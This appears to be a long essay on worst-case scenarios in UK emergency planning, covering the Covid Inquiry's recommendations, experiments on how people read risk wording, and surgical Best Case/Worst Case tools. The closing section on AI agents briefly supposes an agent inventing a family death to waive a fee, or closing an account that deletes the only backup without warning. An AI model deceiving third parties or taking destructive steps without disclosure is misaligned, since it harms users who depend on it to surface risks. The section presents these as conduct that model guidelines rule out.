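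Whitty gave another reason for the inaction, one that is harder to address with better briefings. According to the BBC (2023), he told the Inquiry that government treats a geopolitical threat with high predicted deaths differently from a natural one, and that the system is "surprisingly bad" at responding to natural threats. Whitty had given some of the warnings himself, so he had an interest in blaming the system that received them. But when counsel asked Sedwill, who was in charge of national security as well as the civil service, why levels of alarm were no higher on 28 February, he replied that they "should have been."

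## What was proposed in place of a single worst case

Sedwill told the Inquiry that Cabinet should have heard what experts expected to happen. In 2011, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had similarly asked for more weight on the most probable scenario. Later reviewers asked for several scenarios for each risk, and Hallett formally recommended this in 2024. The government has since changed much of how it assesses risks, but it still describes nearly all of them with a single reasonable worst case.

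### The most probable scenario

The committee's idea works well once an emergency has begun. In autumn 2009, a published forecast would have given newspapers a better number than 65,000 deaths. In February 2020, advisers would have had to tell ministers whether they expected the epidemic to be bad in order to publish a forecast.

The most probable scenario is much less useful for planning years ahead. In any five-year period there will most likely be no influenza pandemic, which leaves planners nothing to prepare for. They could instead assume that a pandemic comes and ask which kind is most likely. The 2019 assessment points to a moderate one like that of 1957, but a health service prepared only for that would have been far too small for COVID-19. So the most probable scenario should be presented alongside the worst case, mainly during an emergency, and can't replace it.

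### Several scenarios for each risk

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the first outside review of its risk assessment method. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* is the public account of that review. The Academy consulted more than 130 users of the assessment in departments, local resilience forums and public bodies, studied how industry handles risk, and gave the government 13 recommendations in September 2021. A House of Lords committee also looked at scenarios and likelihood that year, in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The Cabinet Office says officials drew on both when they revised the method.

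The engineers recommended a range of scenarios for each risk, partly because different versions of an event can need different responses. They also pointed out that a single scenario can understate the total risk. In an invented example, a severe flood has a 1% chance each year and would cost £10 billion, a moderate one has a 10% chance and would cost £2 billion, and a small one has a 50% chance and would cost £200 million. On average they cost £100 million, £200 million and £100 million a year, so a register that lists only the severe flood covers a quarter of the expected damage.

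The Royal Academy of Engineering also found that the method depended on assumptions that officials may never have explained to the departments writing the scenarios. One was that capabilities built for the worst case would also deal with milder, likelier versions. The 2011 influenza strategy is a counterexample, because officials were ready to cope with hundreds of thousands of deaths but not to stop an outbreak while it was small. Another assumption was that readers would think about variations on the scenario for themselves.

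Several scenarios help planners look for preparations that they will not badly regret, whichever scenario happens. The table gives invented figures for the deaths that two ways of spending the same budget would prevent.

| Preparation | If the pandemic is influenza | If it is a new disease |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile antiviral drugs | 100,000 | 0 |
| Build testing and contact tracing | 40,000 | 150,000 |

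A planner who has only the influenza scenario will buy the drugs. If she also has the other scenario, she can see that the drugs could save up to 150,000 fewer lives than tracing, while tracing could save up to 60,000 fewer than the drugs. On a rule of least regret, she should build the tracing system. But if she believes that more than five pandemics in seven will be influenza, the drugs save more lives on average. To choose well, she needs both scenarios and some idea of how likely each one is.

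The scenarios also have to differ in ways that change what people would do. National Grid's electricity system operator, one of the review's case studies, publishes four scenarios for Britain's energy up to 2050, which vary the speed of decarbonisation and the amount of social change. For pandemics, planners could vary whether people spread the disease before they feel ill and whether a drug already exists. The four resulting scenarios would be more useful than four that differ only in how many people the same virus kills.

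The engineers acknowledged that good scenarios take a lot of data and expert time, and that readers may find the less familiar ones unrealistic. Readers may also assume that one scenario is the likeliest, or that the set covers everything that could happen. The second assumption would repeat the old mistake of treating the worst case as an upper limit, this time with the most extreme scenario in the set.

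### Preparedness in place of likelihood

The Royal Academy of Engineering also proposed a more radical change. Officials would plot impact against the country's preparedness for the consequences, rather than against likelihood. They would build several scenarios for a risk, estimate the harm if nobody responded, and then assess which prevention, response and recovery measures were in place. Risks with high impact and low preparedness would need the most attention. The Academy tried the approach on flooding with participants from the environment department and the Environment Agency, and suggested that the government pilot it on one risk.

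One advantage is that readers would always know whether a figure allowed for countermeasures, because the impact scale would exclude them and the preparedness scale would include them. Officials would also no longer need to guess the probability of events that have never happened. Several witnesses told Hallett that officials had paid too much attention to likelihood. Sir Oliver Letwin, the minister for government policy from 2010 to 2016, argued that a huge event that may not occur for many years will still have huge effects when it does. Hallett agrees that likelihood should carry less weight.

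It has to carry some weight. In the tracing example above, the right purchase depends on it, and the engineers accepted that it would still matter for any capability that cannot grow quickly in a crisis. They also worried that risks the country had prepared for well might lose their funding.

A bigger problem is that governments are poor judges of their own preparedness. In 2019 many people in the UK and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. The scores in the Welsh Government's risk register implied that it had become better able to limit a pandemic's effects. Andrew Goodall, who later became the government's most senior civil servant, admitted to Hallett that the entries were too general and probably gave false reassurance. On a chart of impact against preparedness, overrating preparedness would have moved the pandemic away from the corner for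 risks that need action.

### Recommendation 3

In July 2024 Hallett recommended that the UK's four governments develop an approach to risk that "moves away from a reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios". She wanted them to assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk. She also wanted them to consider how to prevent an emergency, how several risks might combine, how long-term problems affect short-term ones, what each risk would do to vulnerable people, and what the country can do in response. Walport, Vallance, Whitty and John Edmunds, an epidemic modeller, had all supported using a range of scenarios when they gave evidence.

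Hallett wants scenarios "up to and beyond" the reasonable worst case, which could remain as one scenario among several. Officials would then have to plan for some of the outcomes they now exclude as too unlikely. In 2016 that would have meant working through a pandemic with a 10% fatality rate, which health officials mentioned only in a note. She goes further than the engineers, who had asked for a worst case alongside other plausible versions.

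Her next recommendation connects the scenarios to spending, since officials could otherwise write five pandemic scenarios and still stockpile for only one. She wants the governments to write a joint strategy for major emergencies and reassess it at least every three years. It should cover a wide range of scenarios for each type of emergency and explain how the need for infrastructure, technology and skills changes from one scenario to another.

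In Recommendation 3, Hallett also asks for each nation's assessment to reflect its own people, including their health and where they live. When Scottish officials wrote their own risk assessment in 2018, they mostly just replaced the UK's population figures with Scotland's, and Wales still had no national register in June 2024. Hallett set no deadline for Recommendation 3, although she gave the governments 12 months to simplify their emergency committees.

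### What had changed by July 2026

All four governments have responded to the first report, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's running list of its proposals, *Inquiry Recommendations*. The UK government replied in January 2025. The registers are a better guide than the replies to what officials now do, so the table compares the registers with the six parts of Recommendation 3.

| What Hallett wanted governments to assess | What officials do now | How far this meets it |
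|---|---|---|
| A wider range of scenarios | One reasonable worst case for each risk, plus 8 linked scenarios | A little |
| Prevention as well as consequences | Officials assess preparedness along with risk, but their published examples for a pandemic are about coping | Partly |
| Combined effects of several risks | The 2026 guide describes how a power failure would spread to water and communications, but the matrix still has one position for each event | Partly |
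| Long-term risks and their interactions | A separate Chronic Risks Analysis since 2025, and a duty on departments to show how these risks worsen emergencies | Mostly |
| Effects on vulnerable people | Guidance for departments since 2022, and some detail in the guide's entry on flooding | Partly |
| The UK's capacity and capabilities | Officials assess preparedness, but the matrix doesn't show it | Partly |

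The clearest progress is on long-term risks, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, which weaken a country over years. The engineers had advised officials to assess these separately from sudden emergencies but to link the two. Officials separated them in the 2023 register and published the Chronic Risks Analysis two years later. Every time the register changes, the UK government now requires each risk owner to give evidence of how long-term risks interact with the emergency they are responsible for.

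Progress on prevention is harder to judge. In their 2026 guide, officials suggest that businesses prepare for a pandemic by planning for staff absence and broken supply chains, and that charities help with vaccination and care. None of these measures would stop an outbreak early. That is partly because of who the guide is for, since charities don't run national tracing systems, and officials say the examples are incomplete. The UK government also says in the guide that it assesses its preparedness continually, but it doesn't explain how the results change a risk's score.

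The government has mostly not met Hallett's central request, which was for more scenarios. In 2022 officials closed the gap that COVID-19 had exposed by widening the influenza entry to what the Cabinet Office calls "a more generic pandemic scenario". But a generic scenario covers more diseases by giving less detail about each. The 2022 version kept the old influenza arithmetic, and planners can't tell from it whether they will need drugs, tests or isolation wards. In the 2026 guide, officials accept that the share of people who fall ill might differ from the scenario's, but they give no second scenario with a different share.

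Officials do use variants for some other risks, though not for the pandemic. Five numbered risks on the 2026 matrix are split into 13 lettered entries, and the eight extra entries match the eight linked scenarios that officials count. However, the variants are not always the kind Hallett had in mind. The three for flooding cover the sea, rivers and surface water, which are different floods rather than one flood at three levels of severity.

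Hallett called the 2022 changes welcome but unfinished, and said the government had not explained clearly how it would carry out the engineers' advice. Four years after those changes, no public document gives a clear explanation. The classified assessment may contain more. Its 2019 edition had three variations on the influenza scenario that never appeared in the public register.

### The case for keeping one scenario

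The government has a reasonable case for moving slowly, because having one scenario for each risk makes risks easier to compare. If every risk had a mild, a moderate and a severe version, someone would have to decide which to plot, and departments competing for money would have an incentive to choose the severe one.

Local planners also need a figure they can act on. A council can use a single estimate of extra deaths to work out how many mortuary places it needs, but a range from a few hundred to ten thousand is less useful. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that local resilience forums, which are short of time and money, could already struggle to keep up with changes in the assessment.

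Planning for several scenarios also adds work, since three versions of each of the 95 entries would make 285 scenarios. The workload grows faster if officials also examine how risks combine, because 95 events make 4,465 possible pairs (95 × 94 ÷ 2). With three versions of each event, each pair would have nine versions, or 40,185 in all. Hammond objected to planning with several pandemic scenarios for this kind of reason. Vallance told Hallett that during the pandemic, ministers' requests for modelling of "different and very specific scenarios and policy options" overwhelmed SPI-M-O.

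People may also make poor use of several scenarios. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, defended SAGE's practice of giving ministers one agreed view. He argued that a prime minister who heard a range of opinions would just ask which expert to listen to. He was talking about scientists, but a minister given five scenarios could just as easily ask which one to believe. Swine flu gives this some support, because most people remember only the largest of Donaldson's six totals.

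These are good arguments against writing many scenarios for every risk, but weaker ones against writing a few more for the worst risks. Only six positions on the 2026 matrix have the highest impact score, and two extra versions of each would add 12 scenarios to the existing 95. Officials could keep scoring a single version of each risk so that risks remain comparable, and use the others for planning. They did some of this work for the pandemic in the 2019 variations.

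A local planner needs a figure for each decision rather than one for each risk. She can use the severe scenario to work out how many mortuary places to find, and might use a moderate one to estimate how many staff will be off sick in an ordinary bad winter. To plan for contact tracers, she needs a scenario in which an outbreak is still small enough to stop. If national officials choose the figure for each task, she has no more numbers to deal with than she has now.

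Hammond also argued that the country should build general capabilities and adapt them quickly, because nobody can plan for everything. That is sensible, but officials can't tell from one scenario which capabilities are general. Antiviral drugs and contact tracing both seem useful against influenza, and officials would have to consider a second disease to see that contact tracing has much wider uses.

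As the six totals showed, a range is of little use without probabilities. Officials can give probabilities in the national register, and they do for the one scenario they publish. The Royal Academy of Engineering notes that people who write scenarios usually set likelihood aside so that it doesn't limit their imagination. That is fine while they are writing, but each scenario in the finished set needs a rough probability, or readers will supply their own.

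### Saying how sure the advisers are

Risk registers are written between emergencies, but ministers get most of their worst cases from advisers during one. Hallett proposes that these advisers routinely state how confident they are. SAGE graded its conclusions by confidence only occasionally during the pandemic, and Whitty told her that the group should have had the discipline to separate high from low confidence from the beginning. Hallett also wants the minutes to explain where the uncertainty comes from and to give ministers a menu of possible responses.

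Ministers need to know both the probability of a worst case and how much confidence to place in it. At the end of February 2020, Vallance gave the worst case a 1 in 5 chance. A minister could have treated that estimate as settled if it had rested on a century of good records, but if it rested on a few weeks of patchy reports from abroad, it could have become 1 in 20 or 1 in 2 within days. The average loss looks the same in both cases, but in the uncertain one ministers have much more reason to pay for better information and to prepare anything that takes a long time to set up.

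Labels of this kind take almost no effort to add, though a committee may need longer to agree on a confidence level as well as a conclusion. Graham Medley estimated that reaching agreement delayed SAGE's advice by two days at most. A single label can also hide disagreement, since "medium confidence" could mean that everyone was unsure or that half the members were certain and the other half disagreed. Mark Woolhouse argued that SAGE put too much emphasis on consensus and too little on minority views. Hallett thinks that recording every opinion would have been too slow, and on balance she defends the consensus system.

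Her other proposal, training in modelling, is meant to let ministers and officials question the advice and explain it accurately to the public. There is strong evidence that they need such training, but weaker evidence that it would work. Vallance said that he often had to explain the same concept many times. In May 2020 he wrote of Johnson's grasp of the different kinds of test that "he holds it in his head for a session and then it goes". People would presumably forget a course taken years before an emergency at least as fast, and ministers change jobs often. Regular exercises with scenarios and forecasts might have a more lasting effect, and Hallett separately recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years.

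The 19 formal recommendations in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report do not include confidence levels or training, so governments can respond to all of them without addressing either. In March 2026 the Inquiry had still not received a response to the report from any of the four governments. Even good training would not reach most of the people who read about a worst case in a newspaper, so for them officials can only improve the statement itself.

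## What experiments show about how people read a worst case

Officials can print a milder outcome beside the worst case, replace a word such as "unlikely" with a percentage, or give a range instead of one figure. Psychologists have tested all three on volunteers, mostly with imaginary storms, floods and volcanoes. Doctors have tested something similar with patients deciding about an operation. The results mostly favour giving people more than one number. But most of the volunteers were students or paid online participants with nothing at stake, so the results are a weak guide to what a minister would do.

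### A worst case on its own

Some weather forecasters believed that the public would find it useful to hear the worst case. Susan Joslyn, Sonia Savelli and Limor Nadav-Greenberg tested this in four experiments, reported in *Reducing Probabilistic Weather Forecasts to the Worst-Case Scenario* (2011). Undergraduates made decisions that depended on high winds or low temperatures. Some saw only the bad end of an 80% interval, a range that should contain the actual weather eight times in ten. For example, they saw a wind speed that the real wind would exceed one time in ten. Others saw both ends of the interval, or no range at all.

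Students who saw only the bad end of the range had a more distorted idea of the coming weather than the other students. The researchers attributed this to anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just heard. Suppose forecasters expect a wind of 30 miles an hour, with a one in ten chance of more than 45 and a one in ten chance of less than 20. Someone who hears only the 45 might expect 38 or 40. If he also hears the 20, he has a reason to expect something in between.

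This supports publishing a milder figure beside the worst case. But Donaldson's milder figures did little to help newspaper readers in 2009, who were in much the same position as the students who saw only the bad end. Joslyn and her colleagues controlled what each student read, which a government can't do once a figure is in the press.

A frightening figure can also keep influencing people after it is withdrawn. In the two hurricane experiments in *Weather Warning Uncertainty*, participants watched videos of successive warnings about an approaching storm. Those who saw a category 5 warning, the most severe, at any point in the sequence generally overestimated the threat, even if later warnings downgraded the storm. The size of the effect depended on what the researchers asked them to judge. If readers treat death tolls in the same way, many would have kept thinking of 65,000 deaths after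 the figure was cut to 19,000 in September 2009.

A revised probability seems to work differently. According to Pacific Standard's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*, the researchers Maglio and Polman told passers-by that climate change had a 30% chance of making barn swallows extinct by 2050. Some people heard that the estimate had recently risen to 30%, others that it had fallen to 30% or had not changed. Those who heard of a rise felt extinction was about 11% closer than those who heard of no change, and 36% closer than those who heard of a fall. Compared with no change, a fall therefore had about twice as large an effect as a rise.

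The hurricane experiments varied the severity of the event, while the swallow experiment varied its probability. It may be easier to reassure people by lowering the probability of a frightening scenario than by replacing it with a milder one, but neither group of researchers compared the two. Maglio and Polman's result also suggests that advisers in February 2020 could have made the danger feel slightly closer by telling ministers that the chance of the worst case had risen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, rather than giving only the latest figure. Ministers might still not have acted on that feeling.

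### What "can" happen

People often state a worst case by saying what "can" or "could" happen. *Can > Will: Predictions of What Can Happen are Extreme, but Believed to be Probable* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) reports that speakers use "can" for outcomes at the edge of what is possible, and that listeners think those outcomes fairly likely.

Juanchich and colleagues describe experiments in which participants see a chart of how often each outcome occurred, then choose a value to complete a sentence about what is possible, certain or unlikely. Most choose the lowest or highest value on the chart. For what "will" happen, they tend to choose the minimum, which occurred in only 5% to 10% of cases, although people generally take "will" to mean a probability close to 100%. People usually use "unlikely" for chances of 10% to 40%, but for what is "unlikely" participants choose values above the maximum,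 which never occurred.

In an invented example, 10 out of 100 laptop batteries last two hours, 80 last three and 10 last four. A speaker can correctly say that the battery "can last four hours" and "will last two hours" if she means "at most four" and "at least two". A listener who takes "can last four hours" as a description of a typical battery will be disappointed nine times in ten. People misread the reasonable worst case in the same way, by mistaking a limit for an estimate.

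The effect may be stronger for bad news. Filkukova and Teigen's *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* reports five experiments in which people estimated how often cosmetics, drugs and other products would have an effect that they "can" or "will" cause. People thought harmful side effects that can happen were more frequent than the products' intended benefits. A reader who treats "deaths could reach 4,000 a day" like a warning on a packet of pills will therefore probably overestimate the chance of that many deaths.

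Speakers could avoid some of this by adding the frequency, as in "the battery can last four hours, and about one in ten does", which is the same remedy as printing a probability beside each scenario. But participants in these studies were reading about consumer goods, and they might treat a government's warning with more care or more suspicion.

### When the unlikely event happens

Advisers sometimes avoid giving a probability because they fear looking foolish if it later seems wrong. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2018), studied how an expert's credibility changes when an event he called unlikely happens. In their first experiment, participants read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist used words, a number or both to give the chance that lava would travel 3.5 kilometres. The participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy he seemed, learned that the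 lava had travelled further than that, and rated him again. The second and third experiments used a flood and a forest fire.

| Participants | How the expert stated the chance | Loss of credibility after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 291 | "unlikely", "20% likelihood", or both together in either order | greatest for "unlikely" alone, least for "20%" alone |
| 243 | "unlikely", "20%" or "10–30%" | greatest for "unlikely", about the same for the other two |
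| 246 | "20%", "10–30%" or "15–25%" | no significant difference |

The expert lost credibility in every version, even when he had said that the event had a 20% chance. Strictly, he had not been wrong, because such events should happen one time in five. In the first experiment, the wording explained only about 8% of the variation in how much credibility he lost, but 22% of the variation in how correct people thought the prediction had been.

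Jenkins and colleagues think the word "unlikely" does worse because it directs attention to the event not happening, which makes the event more surprising when it does happen. A follow-up, *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2018), found that people judged a prediction less correct when its wording had drawn attention to the outcome that didn't happen. An expert who says "there is a chance" of a flood may therefore do better after a flood than one who calls it "unlikely", even if both mean 20%.

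The order of words and numbers also matters. People who read "unlikely (20% likelihood)" still tend to think of outcomes that never happen, but Jenkins and colleagues report from another of their studies that "20% likelihood (unlikely)" almost removes this effect. Juanchich and Sirota ran four experiments with predictions of sea-level rise to test whether numbers, alone or beside words, would make people less likely to think of extreme outcomes. The tendency persisted when the number followed the word. Officials who want to keep labels such as "highly unlikely" should therefore put the percentage first.

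This matters for the national register because it contains so many unlikely events. If, for illustration, each of its 87 standalone risks had a 2% chance of occurring within five years, and they were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.98⁸⁷, or about 83%. A government that calls each of them unlikely should expect to have to explain itself when one occurs, and the experiments suggest that it will find this easier if it has published percentages. They also suggest that it loses nothing by publishing a range, though the register's bands are proportionally wider than any range Jenkins and colleagues tested.

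This evidence covers only forecasters embarrassed by an event that happened, but in 2009 and 2020 the trouble came when the frightening event did not happen. In an earlier study by the same team, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, wording made no difference before participants knew the outcome. According to Jenkins and colleagues, it also made no difference when a "likely" event failed to happen. So the experiments don't show that stating a probability would have protected Donaldson, although it would have given him a better answer to his critics.

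Wording had little effect on what people said they would do. In the volcano experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate a city three kilometres away, and in the others they said how much they would pay for home insurance. People were willing to pay more after the disaster, but this hardly depended on how the expert had expressed the chance. Many participants chose to evacuate "just in case", but the city was imaginary, so their choice had no real consequences. Jenkins and colleagues mention another volcano study, by Doyle and others, in which more people recommended evacuation after seeing numerical ranges than after seeing words, but its probabilities were much higher, at around 50% to 80%. In February 2020, ministers had a numerical probability, 1 in 10, and did little with it. The experiments give no strong reason to think that a better-worded probability would have changed their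 decisions.

### What people imagine inside a range

A numerical range does not show how likely the values inside it are. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (*At Home on the Range*, 2015) ran three studies asking people how they pictured those probabilities. The answers varied widely, and the pattern was similar whether the range described a probability or an outcome such as a temperature.

The differences can be large enough to change a decision. Suppose officials announce that a winter epidemic will cause between 100 and 1,000 deaths in a county, and a hospital manager will run out of mortuary space if there are more than 800. The table shows the chance of running out as estimated by three readers who trust the range completely but differ about how likely the numbers within it are.

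| What the reader assumes | Chance of more than 800 deaths | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The middle is most likely, and the chance falls steadily to zero at both ends | 10% | 550 |
| Every value is equally likely | 22% | 550 |
| The chance rises steadily from zero at the bottom to its highest at the top | 40% | 700 |

Education doesn't reliably lead people to the first of these. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports experiments in which people who were good with numbers made more accurate estimates overall, but were also more likely to assume that every value in the interval was about equally probable. A minister who is good with numbers may therefore still misread a range from scientists.

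Readers may also interpret a range in the way that suits them. In two studies, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017, *Seeing What You Want to See*) found that people's motives affected how they saw the probabilities inside an ambiguous range. Given "100 to 1,000", a minister can treat the low end as the likely result if they want to keep the shops open, or the high end if they want to close them. Adding one number to show which part of the range is most likely would remedy this.

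Advisers have an incentive to make their ranges wide. *Boundary effect* points out that a wide range is less informative when forecasters issue it but may look better afterwards, because people count every value inside it as something the forecaster anticipated. An adviser worried about blame can therefore protect himself by raising the worst case. This helps him less if people remember only the top of the range and compare it with a mild outcome, as they did in 2009.

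### Best case, worst case and most likely case

Surgeons face the problem more directly than most advisers, because they propose a plan to someone who usually can't judge it and who will bear the result. They traditionally list the risks and benefits of an operation, but a frail patient who hears that she has a 30% chance of kidney failure and a 20% chance of pneumonia may still have no idea what her life would be like in six months.

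Surgeons at the University of Wisconsin developed the Best Case/Worst Case method to deal with this. The surgeon tells a short story about the best, worst and most likely result of each option, and uses a simple chart to compare the options. The American College of Surgeons' guide, *Best Case/Worst Case Framework for Communicating Bad News*, recommends the method partly as a way to avoid "bombarding patients with statistics". The table gives an invented example for a frail 85-year-old woman with a perforated bowel.

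| | With surgery | Without surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Several weeks in hospital, then home with daily help | A few comfortable days with her family |
| Most likely | She survives but moves to a nursing home | She dies within two days, with medicine for the pain |
| Worst case | She dies in intensive care after weeks on a ventilator | She dies within hours, before the medicine has controlled the pain |

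A worst case in this form belongs to a particular option, so the patient knows which countermeasure it assumes. The same layout would have suited the choice over the second lockdown. The method's weakness is that it gives no probabilities, so the patient learns which result is most likely but not whether the worst case has a 2% or a 30% chance.

The first study, by Taylor and colleagues (2017), measured how surgeons' conversations changed after they learned the method. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, it covered 32 patients aged 68 to 95; 12 talked to a surgeon before the training and 20 afterwards. The median score on a standard scale for shared decision-making rose from 41% to 74%. Trained surgeons were more likely to speak of a partnership with the patient and to mention what the patient wanted. The digest's reviewer considered the study far too small for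 much numerical analysis. The study also scored only transcripts, which show what the surgeon said but not what the patient understood.

Patients don't clearly prefer to hear the best and worst cases. In *Communication Frameworks for Palliative Surgical Consultations*, Blumenthaler, Robinson and colleagues (2023) showed people with advanced cancer two videos of a surgeon discussing treatment, one with the best and worst cases and one with a list of risks and benefits. Of the 58 who finished, 22 preferred the surgeon who used the best and worst cases, 21 preferred the other and 15 had no preference. Patients rated the surgeon who used the best and worst cases slightly higher, by 0.3 of a point, for both listening and trustworthiness. Those who had less trust in doctors were more likely to prefer that surgeon, which is encouraging for governments that have to warn people who distrust them.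 But the researchers didn't ask which surgeon left patients better informed.

A version for intensive care comes closest to the situation of ministers in an epidemic, because in both the prospects change from day to day. Zimmermann, Zelenski and colleagues (2021) developed it with 48 trauma clinicians and piloted it. Each day the team notes any event that has changed the patient's prospects, such as an infection, and updates the best and worst cases on a chart near the bed. Nurses and doctors then tell the family what they hope for and what worries them. During the pandemic, *Best Case/Worst Case* (Schwarze, Zelenski and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method for the families of isolated COVID-19 patients, but it describes the tool and does not report an experiment on it.

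Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units*, introduced the daily version at eight large American trauma centres. They estimate that staff used it for 1,354 of 1,849 eligible patients, or 73%. Clinicians said in interviews that families followed a worsening prognosis more easily because they had seen the best case decline over several days, and were less shocked when a decision had to be made. If the same is true of ministers, regular updates of the scenarios in February 2020 would have helped them notice that the worst case was becoming the likely one. The evidence comes only from staff, because the researchers had no direct access to families' accounts.

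It is not surprising that newspaper readers had trouble with "reasonable", because even trained clinicians misread "best". Some thought the "best" case meant the best decision, and wrote that the family should choose comfort care. Fritz and colleagues had to explain that it meant the most favourable plausible outcome of the treatment the patient was receiving. Other clinicians worried that families would take the best case as a promise, and that the worst case would frighten the relatives of patients who were doing well.

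Teams also found the method hard to keep up. It took only one or two minutes per patient, but busy teams skipped it. After 12 months, seven of the eight centres had stopped using the chart, though staff at four of those seven still routinely talked about best and worst cases. Governments have had similar trouble maintaining their pandemic plans between emergencies, so anyone who proposes updating several scenarios every week in a crisis should specify who will do the work.

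The project is part of a randomised trial in which centres switch to the method at different times, so researchers can compare periods with and without it. According to UC Davis' *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Scenario Planning for Older Adults*, the researchers plan to follow about 4,500 patients and survey 1,500 relatives about the quality of communication. They will also measure clinicians' distress and length of stay in intensive care. None of these outcomes would show whether relatives knew how likely the worst case was.

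### Remedies these experiments did not test

Hine's proposal to reconsider the name "reasonable worst case" is the easiest remedy to adopt and among the least examined. None of these researchers compared that phrase with an alternative such as "severe planning case", and Hine's own evidence came from interviews.

These studies did not test Hallett's proposal that advisers state their confidence separately from the probability either. The nearest evidence is that experts who gave a wide range kept as much credibility as those who gave a narrow one, which suggests that experts lose little credibility by admitting uncertainty. Her proposal to train ministers has even less support, because Taylor and colleagues trained the surgeons who gave the warning, not the people who received it. The studies also did not compare three scenarios with five, or check whether readers notice that a death toll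 assumes no countermeasures. The Best Case/Worst Case studies can't settle whether a government should see three scenarios or five, because their patients chose between two or three treatments, while a government has to choose among dozens of measures that it can combine.

A new name would be easy to test. Suppose 30% of people mistake a "reasonable worst case" for a forecast and a better name would reduce that to 20%. An experiment with about 290 readers for each name would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Paying participants 60 cents each, as Jenkins and colleagues did in their volcano experiment, would cost about $350. A more realistic version would give journalists Donaldson's six totals, with different names and probabilities attached, and count how many put 65,000 in the headline.

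## How AI systems now tell people what a plan could do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or the commands that control a computer. A user gives it a goal, and it drafts a plan, asks for approval and then acts. Companies now sell agents to people with no technical training. Some ChatGPT subscribers have a "dot", an assistant that works between conversations and can buy things once the user approves. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* advises users to tell it to show the full cost, including tax and recurring charges, before each purchase, and to treat a budget as a limit rather than permission to spend.

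A shopper can judge the worst case for a coffee maker without help, but the task is harder for the owner of the small firm, whose agent proposes to move her customer records to a new supplier. Suppose the plan is to copy the records, check them and close the old account. Each step looks sensible, but she may not know that closing the account deletes the only backup. She also depends on the system that proposed the plan to warn her about it.

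### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The current version came out on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI explained it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model should account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions and be truthful about what it is unsure of. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which is mentioned in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

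The most relevant section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers side effects, the changes an agent makes besides the one the user wanted. OpenAI wants its models to control these and tell the user about them. Until October this was a root-level rule, which users cannot override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that it is now a user-level rule, which a user can explicitly set aside. He regrets the change but says it may make little practical difference, given what users could already do.

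The owner of the firm could therefore waive a warning she has never seen by telling the agent to get on with the job and spare her the details. OpenAI generally holds that a model should point out consequences a person may have overlooked and then leave the decision to that person. It wants to avoid a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants. This is a good reason to let people take risks, but a weaker one for letting them decline to hear about a risk before they know how large it is.

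Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of the examples in the new version. Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours to finish the job, and it must not exceed either even if doing so would help the user. In another example, a user wants a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and the model finds that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. It must not invent a death in the family, and should say that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

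The $4,000 limit gives the user part of a worst case, because it sets the most the trip can cost if the agent keeps to it. But it covers only money. The agent could stay within the budget and still book non-refundable tickets for the wrong week.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Few people would want an agent to invent a death, but it is harder to decide which of a hundred unlikely side effects the agent should mention when it asks for approval. A general rule to communicate side effects doesn't settle that.

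Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions when it is working on its own, because mistakes can then spread further. It says that stopping to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. It also asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and to weigh how probable, severe and reversible a harm would be. A reasonable worst case is based on the same considerations, but Claude is meant to use them in its own decisions and need not report them to the person approving the plan.

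Neither document appears to require a probability or a worst case. A message such as "This will close the old account. Shall I continue?" would probably satisfy both, but the owner would learn nothing from it about the backup. The developers have a reasonable motive for leaving the form of the message open, because people would soon click through a fixed statement of risk shown before every action. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

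### Whether people can spot a bad plan

A worst case would matter less if approvers could see for themselves when a plan was likely to fail. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people can do this in *Plan-Then-Execute*, in which 248 people recruited online worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent wrote each plan as numbered steps and then carried it out. Three plans were sound and three had flaws. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent as it worked, do both or do neither. For each plan, they said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

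The table shows the results for the 63 participants who could do neither. The trust figures are calculated from the researchers' scores.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Tasks the agent completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currencies | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
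| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted flawed plans 86% of the time and sound ones 87% of the time, so their trust was almost useless as a guide to whether a plan was flawed.

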